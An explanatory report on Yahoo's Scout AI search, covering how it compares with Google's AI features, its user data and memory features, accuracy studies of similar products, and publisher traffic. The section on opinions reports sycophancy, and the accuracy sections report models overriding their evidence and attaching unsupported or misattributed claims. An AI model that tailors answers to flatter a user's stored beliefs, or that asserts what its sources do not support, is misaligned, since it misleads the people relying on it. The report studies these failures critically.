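Google shows AI text in search in two main ways. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the links on some results pages, whether or not the user wants one. AI Mode is a separate conversational view that uses Google's Gemini models. Google introduced it as an experiment in March 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google is testing a new homepage that buries the search button*.

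Google has been making it easier to get from AI Overviews to AI Mode. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported in August that some AI Overviews on desktop were opening fully expanded, with a box labelled "Ask anything". Typing a follow-up question there launched AI Mode. Previously the box appeared only after the user clicked "Show more".

In September, Google tested an AI Mode button in the search bar on results pages (Schwartz, *Google Search Bar Testing AI Mode Button Inside Search Results Page*, 2026). In mid-November, it was testing the removal of both the AI Mode tab and the "Ask anything" box (Schwartz, *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, 2026). Days later, Google began rolling out a new desktop homepage worldwide. It has a sidebar of recent AI searches and new buttons for making images, uploading files and brainstorming with Gemini (Mehta,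 *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button*, 2026). Google is phasing out the old Search button, but pressing Enter still brings up regular results, not AI Mode.

| | Yahoo Pivot Search | Google AI Overviews | Google AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings up the AI text | The user picks a Scout suggestion or switches to Scout | Google adds a summary to some results pages | The user clicks a button or asks a follow-up question |
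| Where the links are | In the traditional results, which the user can switch to | Below the summary | Within the answer, or in regular search |
| Change in late 2026 | Launched on 10 November | Some now open fully expanded on desktop | The homepage button now switches both ways |

The main difference is that Google may show users a summary they didn't choose, whereas Yahoo describes Scout's answer as an option. This difference is smaller if Yahoo still puts its own summaries on results pages. After a couple of days with the Scout beta, Siegler thought Google's AI Mode felt like "shoving Gemini" into Google Search and found Scout different and "maybe even a bit better". Both products have changed since.

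In the last week of November, Google changed the AI Mode button on its homepage so that repeated clicks switch between ordinary search and AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, said the change was reminiscent of Yahoo's design and described it as search engines copying each other.

The similarity is weak evidence that Google copied Yahoo. Google made its change about two weeks after Yahoo's announcement, but it had been testing a new homepage for months. Yahoo's app already had a toggle in January, and Near Media compared it at the time to one that Google had used for Gemini. A button that switches between a page of links and an AI interface is also a fairly obvious solution for any company that has both.

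## Personal data, memory and Scout in Yahoo's other products

Yahoo says it can tailor Scout's replies using what it knows about its users. In November it added Scout Memories, which keeps details from their earlier Scout activity. Yahoo has promised not to use the data for AI training, but that promise doesn't cover advertising, which Yahoo sells based on much of the same information.

### Half a billion profiles and 18 trillion events

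At launch, Yahoo said Scout was "informed by" 500 million user profiles, a knowledge graph of more than 1 billion entities and the 18 trillion "consumer events" that occur across its services each year. Yahoo cited internal data for these totals.

Suppose someone asks Scout, "Did the Jets win?" The knowledge graph can show that two well-known teams have that name, New York's football team and Winnipeg's ice hockey team. The user's profile might show that they follow the Winnipeg team. If it doesn't, recent events, such as a surge of clicks on hockey scores that evening, could suggest that most people mean the hockey game. The graph poses little privacy risk because it holds facts about the world, but the profiles and events are records of people.

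Yahoo has not defined an event precisely, but Fast Company Middle East gives the example of searching for a favourite team's score. Eighteen trillion events a year across 500 million profiles is 36,000 per profile, or about 99 a day. Few people run 99 searches a day on Yahoo, so most events are probably smaller actions, such as opening a page or clicking a headline. Feng told the magazine that every event makes the overall experience smarter, which is hard to believe of repeated visits to the same weather page.

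Yahoo can connect most of this activity to an account. Lanzone said in June that logged-in users make up 75 percent of Yahoo's impressions, according to Axios. This gives Yahoo a head start over a new AI company, which has no data about a person until they start typing.

Yahoo has published no test of how much personal data improves Scout's answers. In January, Lanzone told Fast Company Middle East that much of the personalization was still on the product's roadmap. Yahoo could measure the benefit by showing users two unlabeled answers to their own question, one that drew on their profile and one that did not, and asking which they preferred.

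### How Scout Memories works

Scout Memories will keep "details from previous activity in Yahoo Scout" to tailor later answers, according to the Yahoo announcement that Schwartz quotes. Users can view the memories, delete them or opt out at any time. Yahoo wrote in the future tense, so the feature may not have reached everyone on the day of the release.

Search Engine Land found that Scout's first version listed past queries beside the search box, which let users return to an old conversation. This history was simpler than memory, which can change the answer to a new question without the user reopening an earlier conversation.

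Yahoo has not explained how Scout's memory works. In most products of this type, a language model reads a conversation and writes short notes about the user, which software stores with the account. When the user asks something new, the software picks the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The model itself does not change. This makes a memory fairly easy to delete, because later prompts leave it out. Removing a detail that a model had learned in training would be much harder.

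Deleting a note may leave the original conversation in place, so the software could write the same note again. Yahoo's short description does not cover this, or how long Yahoo keeps notes and conversations. It is also unclear whether a question typed into Scout on a Yahoo Finance page counts as "activity in Yahoo Scout".

Yahoo's offer to let users opt out implies that Memories is on by default. MyScout, the personalized homepage, began as an opt-in feature, Feng told Axios in March. Google also asks users before turning on its most personal search features. Stein (2026) announced in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* that people could opt in to connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode. The comparison is a little unfair to Yahoo, because a Drive account can contain tax returns and contracts, while Memories uses only Scout activity.

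Microsoft's Copilot is a closer match. On its *privacy controls* page, Microsoft says that Copilot may remember users' communication style, favourite topics, goals and recurring tasks, and explains how to delete one memory or all of them. Yahoo offers similar controls but has been less specific about what Scout remembers.

The new Yahoo Search is available in Europe, but Yahoo did not say whether Memories is. An opt-out default would be harder to defend there, because European data protection law puts special limits on using information about health or political opinions, which people's searches often reveal. A company in Yahoo's position would usually need explicit consent to use it. Yahoo could ask European users for permission first, or leave the feature out.

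### The same question with and without a memory

Suppose a user asked Scout in October which soy sauces are safe for people with coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. In November they ask, "What can I cook in half an hour tonight?"

Without a memory, Scout might search for "30-minute dinner recipes" and suggest chicken noodles with soy sauce. This could make someone with coeliac disease ill, because ordinary soy sauce and many noodles contain wheat.

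Suppose Scout has stored the note "User has coeliac disease". It can then search for "gluten-free 30-minute dinners" and suggest rice noodles with tamari, a soy sauce that usually contains no wheat. If the software adds the note only after the search, the prompt will contain mostly ordinary recipes. Claude will have to adapt them, and could easily replace the noodles but overlook the soy sauce.

The note could also be wrong, since the user may have asked the October question because they were cooking for a guest with the disease. Scout would then leave wheat out of its recipes for months, and the user might never work out why. Yahoo lets people view their memories, but most will not think to check. A line in the answer, such as "These are gluten-free because of a question you asked in October", would reveal the mistake at once. Yahoo has not mentioned a notice like this.

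### What a search reveals to Yahoo's suppliers

Yahoo clearly promises that user data does not train Claude or Bing. It also told Fast Company Middle East in January that it keeps this data internally. That cannot be true of everything a user types, because Scout has to send text to Claude and Bing. Yahoo probably means that it keeps profiles and account records internally.

In the dinner example, Microsoft has to receive the search terms, including "gluten-free" if Scout adds it. Whoever runs Claude for Yahoo has to process the question, the recipes and the stored note. Neither needs the user's name or email address, so Yahoo can remove those, but it can't remove personal details from the question without changing what the user asked. Someone who asks about specialists for a rare illness in a small town may be identifiable from the words alone.

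Microsoft's standard *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) give some idea of what a supplier may collect. They allow Microsoft to record a user's IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection), their requests, the time and the results, and to use this data under its own privacy statement. Where EU data protection law applies, Microsoft and its customer are "independent data controllers", which means each decides for itself why and how it uses the data. A processor would have to follow the customer's instructions. The terms forbid customers from requesting more data than their product needs. They also bar customers from training AI models on Bing's results, which protects Microsoft's content but not the user's searches.

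Yahoo's claim to keep user data internally would be misleading if these terms applied to Scout, but they may not. Microsoft has different terms for customers who use the service through products such as Azure Foundry, and Yahoo may well have its own contract. That contract could bar Microsoft from keeping the searches, and Yahoo could send them from its own servers so that Microsoft never receives the user's IP address.

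Yahoo made its January promise before it announced Memories or the app that accepts spoken questions and photos. Both give Scout more personal data to process, so Yahoo should say whether the promise covers them.

### What Yahoo tells advertisers

Data that stays inside Yahoo can still affect the ads people see. Yahoo (2026) told advertisers in March that Scout meant "richer, more actionable audience signals" from its search data. Rob Wilk, Yahoo's chief revenue officer, said that mail, search and content together gave the company "a multidimensional view of consumer demand in close to real time". Yahoo said that its service for buying ad space on other companies' websites also uses these insights.

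Yahoo can place a person in a group, such as people likely to buy a car soon, and sell advertisers access to the group without showing them anyone's searches. But a person who asks Scout to compare car loans may not expect the question to affect the ads they see on an unrelated site.

MediaPost's *Yahoo Reinvents Ad Formats, AI Experiences* reported that Yahoo's approach offers a "privacy edge" as third-party cookies disappear. Advertising companies use these small files to follow people from site to site, but Yahoo relies on them less because people log in and tell it so much directly. This gives Yahoo an edge over other advertising companies, but it does not mean that Yahoo knows less about its users.

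In describing Memories, Yahoo mentions only future answers and doesn't say whether memories will inform advertising. Facebook's policy is more explicit and now allows the company to use people's interactions with AI to personalize both content and ads, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

### Scout in Mail, News, Finance, Sports and Shopping

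The Scout features in Yahoo's other products, which it calls the Scout Intelligence Platform, differ greatly in how much personal data they use.

| Product | What Scout adds | What it mainly works from |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Summaries, calendar events, help with writing | The user's own messages |
| News | Key takeaways and summaries of readers' comments | One article or its comments |
| Finance | Analysis of companies and share movements, suggested questions | Company news, analyst ratings, accounts and earnings calls |
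| Sports | Game breakdowns | Probably scores, statistics and match reports |
| Shopping | Product comparisons with links to buy | Expert articles and user discussions |
| MyScout | A homepage of tiles | The user's choices, searches and Yahoo accounts |

Summarizing an email or a news article is easier than answering a question from the web. The software already has the right document, and the reader can open it to check. The main danger is omission. For example, a summary of a school's email might mention Friday's trip but omit the form parents must return by Wednesday.

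Yahoo Mail now has Planner, which finds appointments, reminders and school events in messages and turns them into a plan. Advertisers can also place dates in the user's Planner view through a format called Sponsored Events, and the user can choose to add them to their own calendar. The first advertiser was H&R Block, a tax preparation firm, which placed filing deadlines. Clear labels matter because the format puts advertisers' dates, even useful ones like tax deadlines, alongside dates from the user's own messages.

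Yahoo's articles regularly attract hundreds of comments, and a summary of them can make five angry readers seem like a large group unless it gives numbers. Even an accurate summary covers only the views of people who chose to comment.

In Yahoo Shopping, Scout compares brands and products and explains its top picks. Yahoo says this turns hours of research into seconds, but it has not published a comparison of Scout's picks with what shoppers choose on their own. Personal data could improve the picks, since the best running shoe depends on the runner, but Yahoo's launch description mentions only material from around the web.

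MyScout combines the most kinds of personal data, and Yahoo says it also adapts to each user's searches. Some tiles, such as share prices, update in real time, while email and weather refresh through the day. Users choose the tiles and their order, and Yahoo can learn their interests more reliably from those choices than by guessing. For example, someone who adds a Winnipeg Jets tile has told Yahoo which team they follow. Feng told Axios that Yahoo wanted people to get used to the homepage before it made the page more "agentic", meaning able to carry out tasks for them. A wrong guess about a user would then do more harm, because software might act on it.

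### Answering from a narrower set of sources

The two tools Lanzone announced in June as "Scout as a service" use less material than the main answer engine. Ask Kevin O'Connor drew on the analyst's NBA draft guide, articles and show, along with player and team statistics, and sent unrelated questions to Scout. Yahoo planned to keep it running for a few days after the draft so that fans could look up drafted and undrafted players.

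With a small collection, Scout does not have to judge thousands of unknown websites and is less likely to confuse two people with the same name. But it has to recognize when the collection contains no answer. If a fan asked O'Connor's tool to compare two players whom O'Connor had never compared, it could say so, or it could combine separate remarks into a new opinion. The second response would attribute to a real person an opinion that person never expressed, and the imitation of O'Connor's style would make it more convincing.

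A general answer engine should try to establish how good a player is, whereas a tool built on one analyst's work can report that analyst's views accurately and still be wrong about the player. It will satisfy readers who want O'Connor's view, but anyone who wants a balanced forecast also needs other analysts.

In Yahoo Finance, Ask Yahoo Scout can use outside sources as well as the site's own content. This suits questions about shares, because a single publication may miss a story.

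Lanzone told Axios that Scout is "trained on our information". He was probably speaking loosely about grounding, which does not require training a model. The distinction matters for privacy because removing a document from a search system is much easier than removing it from a trained model.

### Personal facts and personal opinions

Remembering a single fact, such as a gluten-free diet, saves the user from typing a couple of words. Memories help more with a long project, such as planning a move abroad or managing an illness, because the user would otherwise have to explain their situation each time. But these conversations also reveal the most about the user. People who use Scout mainly for scores and recipes risk little privacy by using Memories, though they probably don't benefit much.

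Liedtke reported that Yahoo hopes Scout will tailor results to each user's interests. A memory could easily contain a user's opinions too, and those are harder to handle. It makes sense to show more detail about housing policy to someone who is interested in it, but a user's belief that rent control works is a poor reason to tell them that it does.

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. If Scout has stored a user's opinion, the model can agree with it even when the user hasn't expressed it in the current conversation. For example, a tenant whose support for rent control is stored in memory might ask Scout, "Does rent control keep rents down?" The memory could affect the wording, so that Claude stresses the tenants who benefit and plays down any effect on new building. It could also lead Scout to search for "benefits of rent control". Every source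 it retrieved might then be favourable, and the answer could report each one accurately and still mislead. Checking the links would not reveal the problem, because they would lead only to the sources Scout had retrieved.

Yahoo has announced nothing to suggest that it wants Scout to work this way, but its descriptions of Memories are too brief to show whether it has guarded against this. Scout could sensibly use memories for circumstances, such as where someone lives or what they can eat, and ignore stored opinions when a question is about evidence. Yahoo could test this by asking the same disputed questions from accounts whose memories hold opposite opinions, then comparing the searches, sources and answers.

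## How accurate the answers are

Nobody appears to have published an independent accuracy test that includes Scout. Yahoo told Search Engine Land in January that it expected a "very low" hallucination rate, and it claimed in November that accuracy had improved during the beta, but it has released no figures to support either statement.

The November claim compares two versions of Scout, and Yahoo could have tested it by asking both the same questions. If 10 percent of the old version's answers contained an error and 8 percent of the new version's did, someone would have to check about 3,200 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Most reviewers couldn't check that many, but Yahoo could. Across 3 billion answers, each percentage point in the error rate is 30 million answers with an error.

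### Citation recall and citation precision

An answer can be true or false whether or not its sources support it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu et al., 2023) introduced two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

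Suppose Scout writes ten sentences about Norvane Motors, the fictional carmaker whose shares fell, and attaches nine links.

| Sentences | Links | Sentences with full support | Links that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | One each, all to the right article | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | Two, one of them about another company | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | One, to an article on an unrelated subject | 0 | 0 |
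| 9 and 10 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 7 |

$$\text{recall}=\frac{7}{10}=70\%\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{7}{9}\approx 78\%$$

A tester needs both precision and recall, because a company can raise one at the expense of the other. If Scout kept only its three safest links, precision would rise to 100 percent and recall would fall to 30 percent. If it attached five links to every sentence, recall would probably rise, but many of the links would be irrelevant.

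Neither number measures whether a sentence is true. If sentence 3 gives Norvane's delivery forecast and links to an article from April, it counts as supported even though the company cut the forecast this morning. Sentence 9 may be true, but it counts against recall because it has no link.

Liu and colleagues had people judge four answer engines. Recall was 58.7 percent for Microsoft's Bing Chat and 67.6 percent for NeevaAI, and precision across the four ranged from 63.6 to 89.5 percent. Neeva closed its search engine in 2023, and the models behind the other three are long out of date.

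### Tests of similar services in 2026

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well six AI models with web search could answer questions about that day's news. Over two weeks in February, they generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from new BBC articles in six languages. Each asked for a specific detail, such as a figure or a place. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6 percent correct. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the tested model most closely related to Scout's, scored 90.4 percent. GPT-5 scored 85.0 percent, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0 percent.

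Multiple choice makes the task easier because a model that finds only part of the answer can eliminate some options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9 percent to about 71 percent. People don't give Scout five options, so the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use. Language made little difference except in Hindi, where accuracy was 79 percent. Accuracy in French was within 2.4 points of accuracy in English, which is mildly encouraging for Yahoo's expansion into Europe.

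Google's AI Overviews are closer to Scout in format because they are written summaries with links. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered trending US searches for 40 days in March and April and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11 percent of the claims, or roughly one and a half claims per overview, though 42 percent of overviews had no unsupported claims. About 7 percent of all claims did not appear on any cited page, a cited page contradicted about 3 percent, and the pages conflicted with each other on about 1 percent.

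The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not read the social media and video pages that many overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts also looked worse than they were, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers read them. Anyone testing Scout would have the same problem with share prices and sports scores, and would need to save the sources at the same time as the answer.

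The test was lenient in another respect. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link was beside the wrong sentence. The 89 percent pass rate is therefore not comparable with Bing Chat's 58.7 percent recall in 2023.

The AI start-up Oumi checked whether Google's AI Overviews were correct and whether their sources supported them. The New York Times commissioned the analysis, which found that about 90 percent were accurate, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Oumi ran its test in late 2025 and again in early 2026. The newer overviews, which used Gemini 3, were more accurate but had a higher rate of hallucination. In its headline, Oumi called 50 percent of overviews "untrustworthy". The two figures could both be right if many overviews gave the correct answer but added details that their sources did not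 contain. However, Oumi measured hallucination with its own checking model, so it has some interest in finding a high rate.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test with harder questions, which the US radio network ran in July with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots, including Claude, debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 responses, or 7 percent. The equivalent failure in ordinary search, a first page on which every relevant link repeated the falsehood, occurred in 18 of 120 cases, or 15 percent.

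The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's usually failed to. Bing's failures are relevant to Scout, which searches the same index but uses a different model and its own ranking. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed responses still offered useful context and links. The first objection is fair if the aim is to estimate an everyday error rate.

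| Test | Products and models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini | 69 to 96 percent correct on multiple-choice news questions |
| Xu and colleagues, March and April 2026 | Google AI Overviews, which use a custom Gemini model | Cited pages did not support 11 percent of claims |
| Oumi, late 2025 and early 2026 | Google AI Overviews, the later ones based on Gemini 3 | About 90 percent accurate |
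| NPR, July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, with no model versions given; summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo | Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of false stories |

### Which errors survive grounding

When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. They also used three language models to categorize the 1,497 errors that the tested models made with search on. The three assigned the same category to only 54.5 percent of the errors, so each category's share of the errors is approximate.

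Most errors began with the search. In 38.8 percent of them, the system found little or nothing useful. In another 32.7 percent, it found a page on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but models found English pages that put the figure at 10 to 12 percent. Their answers matched those pages, so they could have perfect citation recall and precision despite being wrong.

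Search can also bring in falsehoods that a model would not have produced alone. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* found in August 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time, almost double the rate a year before. NewsGuard attributed this to chatbots no longer declining to answer questions about the news and now searching a web full of unreliable sites, which they often treated as credible. In NPR's later test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. The sources may have misled Claude, or some stories may have had little reliable coverage.

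Outdated pages accounted for few mistakes in the February test. Confusion about time was the main cause of 1.8 percent of errors, although the researchers think the true share is higher because many time-related mistakes also involved the wrong source. Scout's live feeds should keep it from giving old share prices and scores, but they can't help with a shop's opening hours if the only page Bing finds is three years old.

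A model can also misread the right page, but this caused only 3.3 percent of the errors. Dropping an important qualifier, such as "proposed" before a new law, caused another 1.5 percent. A larger share, 8.2 percent, occurred when the model had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Xu and colleagues cite a Google overview that said Artemis II would orbit the Moon, although according to one of the overview's own sources, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

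AI answers sometimes include claims that the cited sources don't support. One AI Overview listed AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella music festival, but none of its cited pages mentioned AXS. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, but the story came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

Yahoo says it makes links prominent partly so that users will trust Scout's answers more. Links make an answer easier to check, but their presence is weak evidence that the answer is right. In the February test, GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8 percent of its responses but ranked fifth of six for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7 percent of its responses, and ranked third. Readers who trust an answer more because it has links, but don't open them, may be worse off than readers who see no links and stay sceptical.

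The error can also be in the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues rewrote US and Canadian questions to include a subtle mistake, such as crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation. Four models that had scored between 88 and 96 percent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 percent on these. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed the mistake 78 percent of the time but gave a correct final answer only 46 percent of the time. It sometimes couldn't find the right information, and sometimes chose a wrong option even after flagging the mistake.

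In NPR's test, by contrast, every chatbot rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv. But that story was prominent propaganda, and NewsGuard chose stories it had already investigated. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76 percent of the rest. Fact-checkers don't cover a small mistake that one user makes about yesterday's news, so Scout's users are probably more exposed to the February problem.

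### How much of this applies to Scout

None of these error rates can be applied directly to Scout. The closest match is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but Yahoo says the beta used the smaller Haiku. Scout also has its own retrieval system, which could matter more than the model, since most errors in the February test came from retrieval. AI companies have released stronger models since February, so the scores probably understate what the best chatbots can do now.

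Yahoo argues that its entity graph and news content will keep hallucinations rare. The graph mainly helps with facts attached to the wrong person or company, which caused 4.5 percent of the errors in the February test. The news content is likely to help more, because the largest problem in the test was failing to find the right article. Yahoo's content might also give Scout access to articles that publishers block other AI companies from reading. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in the test, and the researchers suspect that the BBC's restrictions on crawlers were part of the reason.

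These advantages will vary by subject, so a single accuracy figure for Scout would not show the differences. In AI Overviews, about 95 percent of health claims were supported, but only 86 percent of shopping claims were, even after the researchers removed searches for fast-changing information.

Scout probably answers most factual questions correctly, as comparable services do. It very likely also writes some sentences that its sources don't support, since every similar product that researchers have examined does this. There is no evidence yet for Yahoo's claim that Scout hallucinates less than its rivals.

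### What reviewers saw in the beta

Reviewers who tried Scout in early 2026 mostly liked its answers, but they asked only a few questions and did not check the results systematically. Pierce asked when the Winter Olympics started and got a better answer from Scout than from any other search engine in the comparison, but does not explain what made it better. The opening ceremony was on 6 February and the first curling matches were two days earlier, so an answer with both dates would be more useful than one with only the ceremony.

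In Search Engine Land's trial, Schwartz, who has covered search for more than 20 years, asked Scout to explain search engine optimisation, the practice of making websites rank higher. He found the answer "thoughtful and useful", although he added that not everyone would agree with every detail. This is better evidence than most reviewers' impressions, because an expert can spot a plausible mistake that other readers would miss. Schwartz could not get Scout to produce a stock chart, but that missing feature has no bearing on whether the text was accurate.

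Near Media thought Scout did a "decent job" with local searches but said it had not tried to verify the business listings or reviews. It noticed that Scout seemed to use many of the same directories as Gemini and ChatGPT. If so, all three could give the same wrong phone number, and a user who compared their answers would wrongly think it was correct.

In March, Liedtke asked Scout why one of Silicon Valley's brightest stars had faded, meaning Yahoo. The response seemed insightful to Liedtke and linked to other sites that supported its argument. But Scout wrote that Yahoo's story shows how a company with an early lead "can disappear without continuous innovation", when Yahoo still has a worldwide audience of 700 million, according to Liedtke's article.

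## Links to sources and payments to publishers

Yahoo says it wants Scout to support the publishers whose work it draws on. It offers them prominent links, which may bring visitors, and since November 2026 it has also offered a licensing agreement that should provide revenue. Yahoo has not disclosed how much traffic or revenue publishers receive.

### The old exchange between publishers and search engines

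For most of the web's history, publishers let search engines copy their pages for free because the engines sent readers back. A results page showed only a title and a sentence or two, so anyone who wanted more had to click, and the publisher could earn money from the visit through advertising, subscriptions or sales. Doug Leeds, who co-founded the licensing group that Yahoo later signed with, called this "the implied contract" of the internet in an article from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. In October, Lanzone told a media conference in New York that there had been a "social contract" for the internet's first 27 or 28 years (Katz, 2026, *Yahoo CEO Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Publishers*).

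A complete written answer weakens this exchange because it removes many readers' reason to click. Suppose a trade magazine spends two days finding out why Norvane, the fictional carmaker, cut its delivery forecast, and learns that a battery supplier has failed. In a list of links, the headline "Why Norvane cut its forecast" would attract readers who wanted to know. But Scout could report the supplier's failure in its first sentence. Most of those readers would then no longer need to visit the magazine, which has still paid for the reporting.

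A summary can replace a short news item almost entirely, but a summary of a long profile may make someone want to read the profile more. Before they had language models, search engines already answered some questions themselves, such as what the weather would be. Lily Ray of the marketing agency Amsive told Mashable that Google's AI products extend this "Zero Click" trend (*Yahoo Scout proves AI search can support publishers after all*, 2026).

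Scout searches the web through Bing's index. Publishers can block Bing's crawler to keep their pages out of Scout, but they would also risk disappearing from the ordinary results on Bing and Yahoo.

### How much traffic publishers have lost

Referral traffic is the visits a website receives from links on other services. Chartbeat, which supplies traffic-measuring software to publishers, found that small publishers lost 60 percent of their referral traffic from search, medium ones 47 percent and large ones 22 percent. Mashable gives the period as December 2024 to December 2025. AI answers may not have caused all of these losses, because Google also changes its ranking and readers move to video and social media.

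In October, Lanzone cited declines of 60 to 70 percent. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Yahoo CEO calls AI search an 'existential issue' for publishers*, noted that he didn't name the publishers or specify the period. His figure is close to Chartbeat's for small publishers but about three times its figure for large ones, so it probably doesn't represent the industry as a whole.

A 2025 Pew Research Center study came closer to measuring the effect of the AI text itself. It examined Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent on pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1 percent of visits. The comparison is imperfect because Google shows summaries more often for questions, which may have attracted fewer clicks anyway. But the 1 percent figure is a direct count, and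 it gives little reason to expect citations to replace lost visits.

People report clicking on sources more often than Pew counted. In the Reuters Institute's research, a third of users said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28 percent said they rarely or never do. The two studies measured different things, since people who believe they check sources may still skip them on most searches. Pew's count is the better guide to how many visits a publisher will get.

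The losses have also reached companies that earn money from publishers' pages. Taboola, which places ads and recommended articles on news sites, blamed AI summaries for a 6.9 percent fall in its revenue (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT reaches a fifth of Google search volume as Taboola blames AI*). Taboola has an incentive to blame something outside its control, but its explanation fits the traffic data.

### What Scout's links look like

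Scout places wide blue highlights over parts of its text. In the first version, moving the mouse over a highlight showed the source, and clicking opened it. Each response also had a "featured source" in a purple "Read more" section, and answers about entertainment news included large clickable cards with pictures. Near Media described the links as branded, meaning readers can see whose page they lead to.

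These choices address a weakness of numbered citations, which don't show readers where they lead. A publication's name helps readers decide whether to trust the source, and pictures and headlines suggest that there is more to read. Phones have no mouse to hover with, so the preview has to work differently there.

Pierce counted nine links in Scout's answer about the winter storm, including three in the opening paragraph that were highlighted in blue. The page also had a way to see every source at once. Google's AI Mode and Perplexity, another answer engine, gave summaries with a similar structure but put their links behind icons or pale buttons. Pierce concluded that only Scout "seems to actually want you to click the links".

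Not all nine links led away from Yahoo. The "Latest News" section mixed Yahoo's own stories with stories from its partners and links to the rest of the web. Yahoo republishes many partners' articles on its own site, so a reader can click a link to another publisher's story without leaving Yahoo. The partner may earn something from this, but it does not get the visit, the reader's email address or the chance to sell a subscription. In March, Yahoo added pages for individual publishers' brands within Yahoo News, which may make those publishers better known but also keep the reader on Yahoo.

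AdExchanger's *Yahoo Says Its AI Isn't Bad For Publishers* noted that Scout's links could lead people to a publisher's website, "including one of Yahoo's". Lanzone told advertisers at the same event that Yahoo is itself a top publisher whose content other answer engines take while sending back little or no traffic. As a publisher, Yahoo has first-hand experience of this problem, but it also has a reason to favour its own pages. Any count of Scout's referrals should therefore separate visits to Yahoo's sites from visits to other publishers' sites.

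In Schwartz's early test, Scout named its sources but supplied links only when he asked how to reach them, according to Search Engine Land. Nobody seems to have repeated the test since the November release.

### Are they more prominent than any rival's?

Yahoo claimed in November to have the most prominent links. Pierce's comparison, the most direct one available, contradicts that claim in one case. Pierce judged Scout's links more prominent than those in Google's AI Mode and Perplexity, but less prominent than the row of news links ChatGPT put at the very top of its page.

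However, Pierce tried only one query, on one day in January, and all these products have changed since then. The query was about breaking news, which suits a row of news links, and ChatGPT might display links much less prominently for a question about tax or cooking. By October, Google had said it was making links to original sources more prominent in its AI search features. Yahoo's claim was probably false for that query in January but could be true now, or Scout's lead over Google could have shrunk.

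"Prominent" can also mean several things. Nine small links at the bottom of an answer are more prominent than three large ones at the top if judged by number, but less prominent if judged by size or position. A fair comparison would put a few hundred varied questions to each service on the same day. For each answer, testers would record how many links appeared before the user scrolled, how much of the screen they took up, whether they named the publisher, and how many led outside the company's own sites.

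Even a clear win would not show that publishers receive more visits. Readers click a link when they notice it and want something the answer lacks. Yahoo's design makes links easier to notice, but the more complete Scout's answer is, the less reason readers have to click. Mashable claimed in a headline that Scout "proves" AI search can support publishers, but its evidence was the number of links its writer saw and Yahoo's statements about them. Mashable's parent company, Ziff Davis, is suing OpenAI over copyright and, like Yahoo, was an early supporter of the licensing scheme that Scout has joined.

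### The missing click figures

A link's click-through rate is the percentage of its views that lead to a click. In January, Yahoo had no data for Scout's links but told Search Engine Land that it expected the rate to be much higher than the industry average. Ten months later, after 3 billion answers, Yahoo must know the rate, but it does not appear to have published it.

If 1 percent of the 3 billion answers led to a click, publishers received 30 million visits, and at 15 percent they received 450 million. Pew found a 1 percent click rate for links inside Google's summaries and 15 percent for ordinary results without a summary, so Scout's true rate could plausibly fall anywhere between them. Some of those visits would have gone to Yahoo's own pages.

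Yahoo also told Search Engine Land that it planned to give publishers data on clicks and impressions (how often Scout displayed their links), possibly through a product like the webmaster tools that other search engines offer. It gave no date, and there is no sign that it has released the product. Bing would remain responsible for crawling and indexing, so publishers would still have to contact Microsoft about pages missing from the index.

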